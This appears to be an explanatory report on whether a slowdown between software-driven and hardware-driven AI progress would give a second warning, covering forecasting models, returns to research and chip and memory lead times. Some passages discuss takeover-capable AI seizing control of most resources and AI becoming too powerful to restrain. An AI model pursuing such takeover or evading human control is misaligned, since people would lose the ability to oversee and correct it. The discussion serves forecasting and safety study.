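# When AI progress from software runs out and hardware takes over: would the gap give a second warning?

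## Three sources of AI progress and the gap between them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a better successor, which could then do the same. AI systems might improve AI by writing better software for existing chips, or by helping to design better chips and manufacture more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use an improved AI system for the next round of research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction that take years.

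The difference in speed could cause AI progress to speed up, slow down and then speed up again. AI systems would first improve AI software very quickly on existing chips, until they had made most of the possible software gains. Progress would then slow until people and machines had built more chips, power stations and factories, after which growth would speed up again, this time in the physical economy. The slow period might give governments and companies a second chance to assess the technology, soon after a year of very fast progress. It might also come too late, because AI systems had already become too powerful to restrain, or pass so quickly that nobody noticed it.

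### A common unit for software and hardware

Researchers compare gains in software and hardware using effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives growth rates for both. The physical computation in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third. At these rates, a developer who had 100 units of computing last year has 450 this year, and those 450 do as much as 1,350 would have done with last year's algorithms. The developer's effective compute has risen 13.5-fold, and it would have tripled even without new chips.

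A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude (OOM), so the example amounts to a little more than one OOM a year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) equates three OOMs, a thousandfold increase, with one jump like that from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Multiplying the two factors treats software and hardware as interchangeable, but they are only roughly so. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same product in their model of AI research, but they cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the gain was about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If some past software progress depended on ever larger runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock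 of chips would make less progress than the historical trend suggests.

### The three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues divide AI-driven progress into three feedback loops. In each loop, AI improves one of the inputs to AI development, and the resulting better AI then improves that input further.

The software loop begins when AI systems do the research and engineering of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They work on everything except the chips, which includes improving the training algorithms, generating training data and finding better ways to use a trained model. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months, though many refinements to an existing model take far less time.

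The chip technology loop makes each chip more capable while the number of factories stays the same. AI does the thinking work of the semiconductor industry: chip design at Nvidia, manufacturing processes at TSMC in Taiwan, and research at ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but a few better chips make little difference. Davidson and colleagues infer that factories would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had doubled roughly every twelve months. Developers could shorten the wait by giving a larger share of the new chips to the biggest training runs.

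The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, build chip factories (fabs) and run them. The extra chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots. A new fab takes years to build. This loop is part of what Forethought calls an industrial explosion, in which the growth of physical production accelerates once AI and robots can build more factories and robots.

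The loops also differ in how far they could go and how likely they are to be self-reinforcing. Davidson and colleagues give the following estimates.

| Loop | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 12 OOMs | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 6 OOMs | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years | About 5 OOMs, and 9 more with all the Sun's energy | About 80% |

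All of these figures are estimates. The paper gives 12 OOMs for software in its body and 13 in its summary, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The last column assumes AI already does all the work in a loop, and it leaves out human obstacles such as regulation or war. A loop accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the one before. For software research, r is the number of output doublings per doubling of input, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

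The loops will probably start in the order of the table. Software research happens entirely on computers. AI companies have direct access to their own workflows, can generate the data that an AI needs to learn the job, and would benefit quickly because the delay is short. Chan and colleagues add that the field has many clear measures of success and that automating it would give a company a large competitive edge. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but people learn much of the skill through apprenticeship at firms that do not build AI. The tasks also vary more, and testing an idea often means making something physical. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots as well as a very wide range of skills, and robotics has advanced slowly.

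Even if AI mastered software research and chip research on the same day, software would pull ahead. At the delays above, a developer could train about four generations of models in the time factories took to make as many chips as already exist. The delay also limits how extreme an intelligence explosion can become. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time, and few people now expect an overnight explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from a careers charity. A burst lasting some months is the more common expectation.

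### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

How the loops follow one another depends a good deal on what software achieves before it slows. Davidson and colleagues sketch three scenarios.

The gradual scenario has no large software burst. Progress picks up, slowly at first and much faster later, as AI takes over chip research and then chip production.

In the bumpy scenario, AI-driven software research quickly gains about three orders of magnitude, one GPT-sized jump, and then runs short of further improvements. The hardware loops are only just starting by then and are slow at first, so progress slows before it speeds up again.

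In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI systems are good enough to cut the delays in making chips and building factories, and hardware takes over at high speed before progress noticeably slows.

The handoff is when new chips, power and factories replace software as the main source of further AI progress. The second window is the time between the slowdown of AI-driven software progress and the start of fast AI-driven hardware growth. Only the bumpy scenario has a clear second window. In the rapid scenario, the handoff happens without a gap. The gradual scenario may well give people more time to respond than either of the others, but it has no burst of software progress, so there is no slowdown to alert them.

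80,000 Hours describes a similar division among people who study the subject. One camp expects steady progress, then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, then accelerating industrial growth. The other expects all of this to build up over 5 to 20 years, led by chips and robots. In the explainer's own account, the software loop fades fairly quickly while industrial growth continues towards much higher limits. That is compatible with a second window but does not establish one, since industrial growth might already be fast by the time the software loop fades.

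The estimates in the table fit poorly with the bumpy scenario. If software has 12 OOMs of room to improve, a burst that ends after three has used only a quarter of it, and a burst that used half would already count as rapid. A clear window would therefore require either that the limits are much closer than Davidson and colleagues suppose, or that the returns to research drop off long before software reaches them.

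Cunningham and colleagues describe one way returns could fall early. They expect AI to help with some parts of model-building far more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other step costs the same as before. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, perfect code would only double the chip's output. Such a stall need not lead to a handoff, though, because it could end without any new factories as soon as AI learned to improve the remaining step.

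Progress would not stop during a second window either. If software gains ceased but physical computing kept growing 4.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, effective compute would grow by about 0.65 OOMs a year, down from 1.13 with both sources. That is a little over half the old pace, and far slower than a burst that had delivered three OOMs in, say, a year. Hardware growth can continue at this rate without robots, because AI companies can already spend revenue and investors' money on more chips. The window closes when AI pushes hardware growth well above its trend. Software progress would then resume too, since Davidson and colleagues expect better hardware to allow improvements that the old hardware could not support.

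Hardware progress may start slowly. Forethought expects the early part of an industrial explosion to be relatively gradual, because people will have to help build the first capable robots. But it adds that AI systems could design the robots and manage the people who build them. The more software has achieved by the handoff, the better they would be at this.

### A first warning, and perhaps another

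The first warning may be arriving already. Chan and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research work largely by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation that the feedback does not yet sustain itself. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9%, while self-sustaining acceleration would take at least 15% per point. They also think the effect has been growing.

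Most of this evidence comes from AI companies. They use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate a substantial part of its research without outsiders knowing. The first warning could therefore go unheeded or reach only a few people.

A second warning, if it came, would have a great advantage because at least one company would already have recorded a software explosion, which today is only a forecast. The hardware phase would also be harder to hide. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, use the term "massive compute automation" for when AI labour or AI revenue raises chip production more than tenfold above its trend. A developer who needed that much hardware would have to work with firms such as ASML and wait for new fabs. AI's power would be obvious to the world, and more companies and governments would have a say in what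 happened next.

But they think there is about a 60% chance that takeover-capable AI arrives without any such expansion. Takeover-capable AI here means AI with a substantial chance of seizing control of most resources, alone or with human partners, despite plausible countermeasures. In that case, the slowdown could begin after a warning would have been most useful. They say they might well revise the 60% estimate, and a commenter on their post disputes it, arguing that past progress came from scaling up chips, algorithms and spending together. The commenter sees no reason for algorithms to start advancing much faster than the other two.

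Whether a second warning would be worth having depends on four things. The point at which software progress slows determines whether the overall pace drops visibly. The length of the gap depends on how long it takes to add chips, power and factories. Someone with the authority to act must notice the slowdown while it lasts and distinguish it from a temporary pause in rapid growth. The AI systems at that point must also still be weak enough, or trustworthy enough, for a human decision about them to take effect.

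## Estimating how far software alone can go

A second window can open only if AI-driven software progress slows before hardware growth speeds up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the most explicit estimate of when software progress would slow. In it, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate the period after AI research is fully automated, holding the stock of chips fixed and assuming that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. But its assumptions are all explicit, so anyone can rerun it and see which ones determine when software progress slows and how suddenly.

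### More researchers, harder problems

When AI research is automated, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the research also uses up the easy discoveries. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate these opposing effects with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling took only three papers, two researchers would finish it in a month and a half, and progress would speed up.

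The dividing line is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. That is the case in which r, the returns to software research, equals 1. Forethought builds the same contest into three equations:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is the thinking done by AI researchers, and C is the computing power available for experiments, which stays constant. The results depend mainly on three exponents. λ accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel, β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, and α is the weight of thinking relative to computing in research. a, b, c and d are constants that make the simulation start at the right speed (the d in dS/dt is the usual sign for a rate of change). The last equation creates the feedback loop by making AI labour grow in proportion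 to software.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives a growth rate for software proportional to S^(λα−β), so each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. With Forethought's median values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this factor is about 0.966, so each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last. The same values give r, which equals λα/β, as 1.2.

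A doubling of software here means any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would. The improvement can make the AI smarter, faster, or able to run on less compute.

With r above 1, these equations imply that software would become infinitely good by a finite date. Forethought therefore adds a ceiling, the effective limits of software, beyond which better algorithms and data can no longer raise what a given amount of computing achieves. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden warn that this rule could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far below the ceiling if further gains required enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software was within a factor of ten of it.

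### Where the inputs come from

#### The initial speed-up

Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. A weaker definition would start the simulation so early that new chips, which the model ignores, would matter a lot. A stronger one would start it after much of the explosion had happened.

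In an earlier survey, five AI researchers estimated how much 900 times the labour would speed up software progress. Asked directly, they said AI progress as a whole would be between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to computing, so it converts that average to a tenfold speed-up for software alone. When the researchers estimated separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.

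AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the research behind a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gives two more estimates. Researchers interviewed for it thought that a tenfold cut in their computing would slow them by 40%, and the forecast derived from this a 21-fold speed-up for the same 900-fold increase in labour. Its breakdown by type of benefit gave 5-fold for an AI that only matches the best human programmers, and 417-fold for one that matches the best researchers. Forethought's own equations give about 15-fold, because thirty times as many researchers multiply the speed by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirtyfold faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

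Forethought chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. Its median is towards the low end of these estimates because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements. This caution seems right, since nearly all the estimates come from people imagining a workplace that doesn't exist yet. In December 2025, AI 2027 added a disclaimer that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

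#### The returns to research

The estimate of r starts from work by Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared the number of researchers in image recognition with the fall in the computing needed to train a system to a given standard. Its central estimate was that efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch's results for less closely related fields, which range from 0.8 for computer chess, through 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for learning Atari games from less data, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

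Davidson then adjusted the 1.4 in both directions. He doubled it to 2.8 because a more efficient training method also lets developers train a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 for this adjustment, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. He then raised the figure to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.

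The other adjustments lowered r. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and without that growth Davidson put r at about 3. They could also make easy discoveries by trying ideas on larger hardware than anyone had used before, and a fixed stock of chips would remove that opportunity. The last reduction, from 1.7 to 1.2, accounts for the progress that weaker AI systems would make before full automation.

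The upward adjustments nearly triple the measured value, and the downward ones then divide the result by more than three. The final 1.2 is close to the measured 1.4 largely because these big corrections cancel out, and most of them are guesses. Forethought spreads its estimate of r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 58% that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump.

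#### The distance to the ceiling

Forethought estimates how far software alone can go by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years. The first AI to automate research might take 10²⁸ operations to train. If an operation is equally useful in a brain and in a computer, AI training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Both figures are uncertain, so Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

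Human learning could itself be far more efficient. People spend at most eight hours a day on focused study, and usually less, which leaves room for a gain of 3 to 10 times. Better teaching material might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300. The brain also seems to learn from too little data for its size, and a calculation based on the scaling rules for language models suggests that a better balance would save about 4.5 orders of magnitude. Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals, might bring another factor of 3 to 100, and a better learning algorithm than the one evolution found might bring a factor of 3 to 30. Combining the best human genetic variants, or letting AI systems share their internal states instead of talking, might each bring a factor of 3 to 10.

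Together these gains would put the ceiling 4 to 14 OOMs above human learning. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, and arrives at a total of 6 to 16 OOMs, with a median of 11. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had earlier estimated 9 to 17 OOMs for a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ operations. The two ranges overlap, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates rest on the same comparison with the brain and share an author. Recorded gains are also much smaller. Epoch found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became two OOMs more efficient in three years, and it has not found a much larger gain over any period.

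When the slowdown starts depends less on the uncertain distance to the ceiling than on the starting value of r. Since r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 after one-sixth of the distance. That is 1 OOM if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away, 1.8 OOMs at the median of 11, and 2.7 OOMs at 16. With the ceiling 11 OOMs away, progress would keep accelerating for nearly 8 OOMs if r started at 3.6, but would slow from the outset if r started at 0.4.

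### How much progress fits into a year

Forethought ran the model on many combinations of values drawn from these ranges. It measured the results in years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, counting gains from both software and computing.

| Amount of progress | Probability that it takes one year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
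| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise rounding these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They count a year of recent progress as one OOM of effective compute, so the upper row covers gains of at least three OOMs, roughly the size of the burst in the bumpy scenario.

Simple arithmetic explains the 57%. Software supplied half of recent progress, so it must advance six times as fast as it did to deliver three years of overall progress in one year. Within Forethought's range of 2 to 32, the initial speed-up exceeds six about 60% of the time. Some slower starts still reach three years of progress because r is above 1, while some faster ones fall short because r is below 1.

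Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely. It requires the ceiling to be more than ten OOMs away, which has a 60% probability in the model, and it almost always requires r to start above 1. If these two conditions are independent, both hold about 35% of the time. In roughly half of those cases, r falls too early for software progress to speed up enough. Forethought considers 30 years of progress in one year out of reach without a fundamentally new kind of AI, because it would take 30 OOMs.

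Two variants test some of the simplifications. In the first, developers must retrain their models from scratch and spend part of each software gain on shortening the training runs. This hardly changes the results, with probabilities of 57% for three years of progress and 19% for ten. In the second, AI's contribution builds up over five years, and the probabilities are 59% and 32%. But this variant also starts with a higher median r (1.7) and a ceiling 14 OOMs away, so the increase to 32% is weak evidence that a gradual build-up makes the burst bigger.

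### A run at the median values

To see what a slowdown would look like from month to month, which the averages do not show, one can run the model once with a speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. By Forethought's measure, software doubled every three months before automation, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days.

The run also needs the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling, and Forethought's paper implies two different values. A footnote uses four doublings per year of progress, which gives 44. But software doubled four times a year and supplied only half of the progress, so the results instead count each year of overall progress as eight software doublings, which gives 88. The published results seem to require the larger number, because ten years of progress amount to 80 doublings, and at four doublings a year even the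 most distant ceiling, 16 years away, would leave room for only 64. The table gives both runs, with the time in months since full automation.

| Event | 44 doublings to the ceiling | 88 doublings to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| r falls below 1 | Month 3 | Month 5 |
| Doublings take longer than the first one did (11 days) | Month 5 | Month 9 |
| Doublings take more than 3 weeks | Month 9 | Month 14 |
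| Doublings take more than 6 weeks | Month 13 | Month 21 |
| Doublings take more than 3 months, the old pace | Month 20 | Month 29 |
| Software gain by then | 7.5 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs |

In both runs, most of the burst comes from the initial jump. The feedback loop then adds little, shortening the doubling time from 11 days to a minimum of 9 or 10. At its fastest, software advances 9 to 11 times as quickly as before automation. The first year brings 3.2 to 4.4 years' worth of progress.

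The slowdown is gradual. Progress is fastest just as r falls below 1, when software still has 3.5 to 5 OOMs left to gain. Each doubling then takes longer than the last. In the shorter run, the first two after the peak take nearly four months and more than five months. Progress takes 17 to 24 months from the peak to return to its old pace. A second window could therefore begin anywhere between month 5 and month 29, depending on how much progress must slow before it counts as a slowdown.

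The slowdown is gradual because r falls by an equal step at every doubling. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until software reached the ceiling, with everything else unchanged, software would get there in 9 to 10 months, still accelerating, and then stop abruptly, which would be impossible to miss. Nobody has evidence about how r behaves near the limits, since no field of AI research has come close to them. The gradual slowdown is an assumption of the model, but a plausible one, because different kinds of improvement would probably run out at different times and make any halt less abrupt.

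### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Critics expect software to stall much sooner. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, 900 times as many researchers would each have a tiny share of the computing power, and most might have little useful to do. Forethought expects several OOMs of algorithmic progress, but it cites the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion could last for more than about one.

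The disagreement is largely about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought sets it to 1 for labour and computing, so adding labour can raise research input without limit, however little computing each researcher has. Tenfold more AI labour, for example, raises research input about 3.2-fold. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input imposes a limit. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights for labour and computing, even unlimited labour could at most double research input, so the median speed-up of 8 would be impossible from the start.

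Historical data do little to settle the question, because labour and computing grew together. Epoch's estimate of r measures effort by the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from their growing supply of chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to correct for this with data on AI companies. It uses growth rates of 1.3 for computing, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for research output, and gives computing two-thirds of the weight in research input. Total research input then grew at about 1.15, which makes r roughly 0.95 when both inputs increase. If only labour increases, r is about 0.3, because labour has only a third of the weight.

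If r were 0.3, software progress would very quickly slow almost to a halt. If the first doubling took one month, the simple formula that Eth and Davidson use, which leaves out duplicated effort, implies that the second would take more than four months and the third more than a year and a half. Software would improve fourfold in the first half-year, a gain of 0.6 OOMs, which is even less than Erdil and Barnett allow.

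Eth and Davidson accept that the objection has merit. They lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. But they offer several reasons why the limit might be less strict than it seems.

Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the number of possible experiments can keep rising without new chips. If algorithms improved so much that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This helps most if experiments on older, smaller models remain informative. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, and use each efficiency gain to make the frontier models better, the number of such experiments may not grow at all. But in that case, extra computing would not have increased the number of near-frontier experiments in the past either,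 since companies used it to train larger models. Computing would then have contributed less to the historical value of r than the critics suppose.

Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing. But Cunningham and colleagues point to faster algorithmic progress in large training runs, which suggests that small experiments would miss some improvements.

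Better thinking might also get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could remove bugs before a run begins, choose the most informative tests, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and compare every result with everything already known. They could also turn to work that needs less computing, such as prompting and the tools built around a model. Eth and Davidson also consider a return to AI systems that programmers design explicitly rather than train. These options give reason to expect that thinking could partly replace computing, but none of them shows that it could keep doing so through a 900-fold increase in labour.

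The forum post proposes an experiment that could narrow the dispute by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much their progress changes. The people interviewed for AI 2027 expected to work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing. Forethought's median values imply 50%. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, as in the post, and the allowance for duplicated effort stays the same, the figure is 40%. These predictions are close together, so the experiment would have to measure progress quite precisely to distinguish them. It would also test only a tenfold change in the balance between labour and computing, whereas full automation would shift it by a factor of hundreds.

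The months it takes to train a frontier model could also hold back progress. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and still use ten times as much effective compute in each. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, and Forethought's variant with retraining supports this.

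Even with r clearly below 1, a smaller burst would be possible. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold (1.5 orders of magnitude) in just under a year, which they compare to the yearly progress of frontier AI from software and hardware together. To an outside observer, that year might look much like the years before it. Progress would be visibly slower in the following years, unless more chips made up the difference.

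### Research speed in 2026

By September 2026, companies had automated enough of their work to allow some early measurements. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the feedback at no more than 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model that month, found no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI.

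This is consistent with Anthropic's count, in which AI was completing 26% of research work largely by itself. If that work took no human time and researchers spent all their hours on the other 74%, they would work only about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining tasks would still limit their speed.

The finding does not rule out a large burst later. In Forethought's model, duplicated effort and fixed computing mean that ten times as many researchers would only double the speed of software progress. A company could therefore have several times its former research labour and still fall short of a twofold acceleration. The critics would expect the same result, largely because computing limits what the extra labour can do. If labour grows a hundredfold or more, Forethought expects progress to keep speeding up, whereas the critics expect a low elasticity to keep its speed almost constant.

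A long period of partial automation would still change where software slows down. Each improvement that people and weaker AI systems find before full automation brings software closer to its limits and leaves fewer easy discoveries for the fully automated researchers. Forethought acknowledges that its main simulation overstates the burst for this reason, even with r cut from 1.7 to 1.2. If AI speeds up research in small steps over several years, full automation will start from a faster pace and add less to it, which will make the later slowdown harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

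## Estimating how long chips, power and factories take

Once software stops improving quickly, an AI company needs more computing power to keep up the pace, and every way of getting it means waiting for hardware to be made or built. The company can send a better chip design to an existing production line, but a large expansion needs more lithography machines, fabs, memory, data centres and electricity. Builders can work on many of these at the same time, so the total wait is closer to the longest single wait than to the sum.

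### From a chip design to a running data centre

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, describes most of the waits in chipmaking. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch by Denain and Rivière (2026), collects construction times for ordinary factories around the world.

| Step | Current lead time | What takes the time |
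|---|---|---|
| New chip design on an existing line | Weeks to start printing, then months to the first finished wafers | Thousands of processing steps on each wafer |
| New manufacturing process | 1 to 2 years | Repeated trial runs to find the causes of defects |
| EUV lithography machine | 12 to 18 months | Precision parts, 4 to 5 months of assembly, installation |
| Advanced fab | 2 to 4 years | Construction, then equipment, then test production |
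| Ordinary large factory | 6 to 12 months in China, usually 2 years or more in the West | Construction and setting up the production line |

Fabs make chips from silicon discs called wafers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns on them. Only ASML makes these machines, which cost about $300 million each. An advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion. *記憶體短缺至2030年*, a report on the memory market by the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, estimates that a fab takes three to five years to reach mass production.

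Even a plant that makes no wafers can take three years from breaking ground to volume production. SK Hynix, the South Korean firm with the largest share of the AI memory market, broke ground on a site in Indiana on 27 August 2026. The site will package and test wafers from South Korea, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*. The company plans to start operating the cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and reach volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

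A data centre is easier to build than a fab, but it needs a grid connection, and the utility may have to add transmission lines or power stations first. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, allows months for installing equipment and years for large structures. The Samsung engineer also cites Epoch's estimate that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing.

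Spending more increases the amount of hardware more than it speeds up its arrival. A company that pays for ten fabs at once gets ten times the capacity of one, but it still waits two to four years. After a software slowdown, hardware would therefore probably improve in steps, with modest gains from better designs in the first year and a much larger jump when the first new fabs opened.

### Memory as the current limit

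In late 2026 the scarcest part is memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* traces the shortage of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, to a lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor faster. According to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029*, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Samsung also expects it to last for years despite heavy investment, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026).

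The main cause is how long fabs take to build. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said extra wafers would take at least four to five years and expected supply to fall over 20% short through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*. The group aims to double its wafer capacity in five years, according to TrendForce's *SK Chair Sees Memory Shortage Through 2030, Eyes Capacity Doubling* (2026). That is growth of about 15% a year, close to the 14% a year that the industry association SEMI projects for leading-edge chips of all kinds.

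These rates are far below the 4.5-fold yearly growth in the computing used for frontier training runs. Most of that growth must have come from better chips, higher spending and a larger share of the world's production. The share cannot keep rising for long. Engadget reports that AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026. If they took the remaining 30%, their supply would rise by only about 43%. HK01 reports that a piece of HBM also uses as much wafer area and packaging capacity as three or more pieces of ordinary memory. If software gains ended while memory was still this scarce, hardware growth might well fall below its old trend before AI could raise it above that trend.

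Memory makers benefit when customers believe that supplies will stay short. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix earned a record $78.3 billion in the quarter when it repeated the 2030 forecast. But the company's order book is better evidence than its forecasts, and HK01 reports that 14 large technology companies have reserved all of its DRAM and HBM capacity until 2029.

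Investors are less sure that the shortage will last. In July 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described their worry that record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, also raises the risk of overcapacity. If there were a glut at the time of the handoff, AI companies could buy memory at once, which would shorten the gap. The same software slowdown could therefore lead to quite a different wait in 2029 than in 2027.

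### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Present lead times are for factories run by people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how physical production could speed up in three overlapping stages once AI takes over.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Phones or other wearable sensors would let an AI watch each worker and give advice in real time, and AI could also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar expect individual workers to become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organisation would roughly triple output again, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who moved into manual jobs after AI replaced them would double it once more.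 Together, these give a twelvefold increase in physical output, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

This stage needs no robots, so it could begin soon after a software burst. But multiplying the factors together probably overstates the gain. Top firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and twice as many workers cannot produce twice as much if they share the same equipment. The gain would be smallest in chipmaking. The Samsung engineer writes that leading-edge fabs are already fully automated apart from maintenance and repair, so better manual work would not raise their output much.

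In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including building more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling with fully autonomous factories would take about a year, and they reach this figure in two ways.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could double is to compare their value with the value they produce each year. The note's appendix states that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital. These figures must be in trillions, but the estimate uses only their ratio. At that rate, factories would take 2.1 years to produce as much value as they are worth. If every new factory immediately helped to build the next one, growth would compound continuously at 48% a year and the doubling would take only 1.4 years. The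 appendix prints the doubling-time formula upside down, but its examples use the correct version. Human labour currently makes up about half of production costs, which would lengthen the estimate, but factories could run day and night, and smarter management might make them two to four times as productive.

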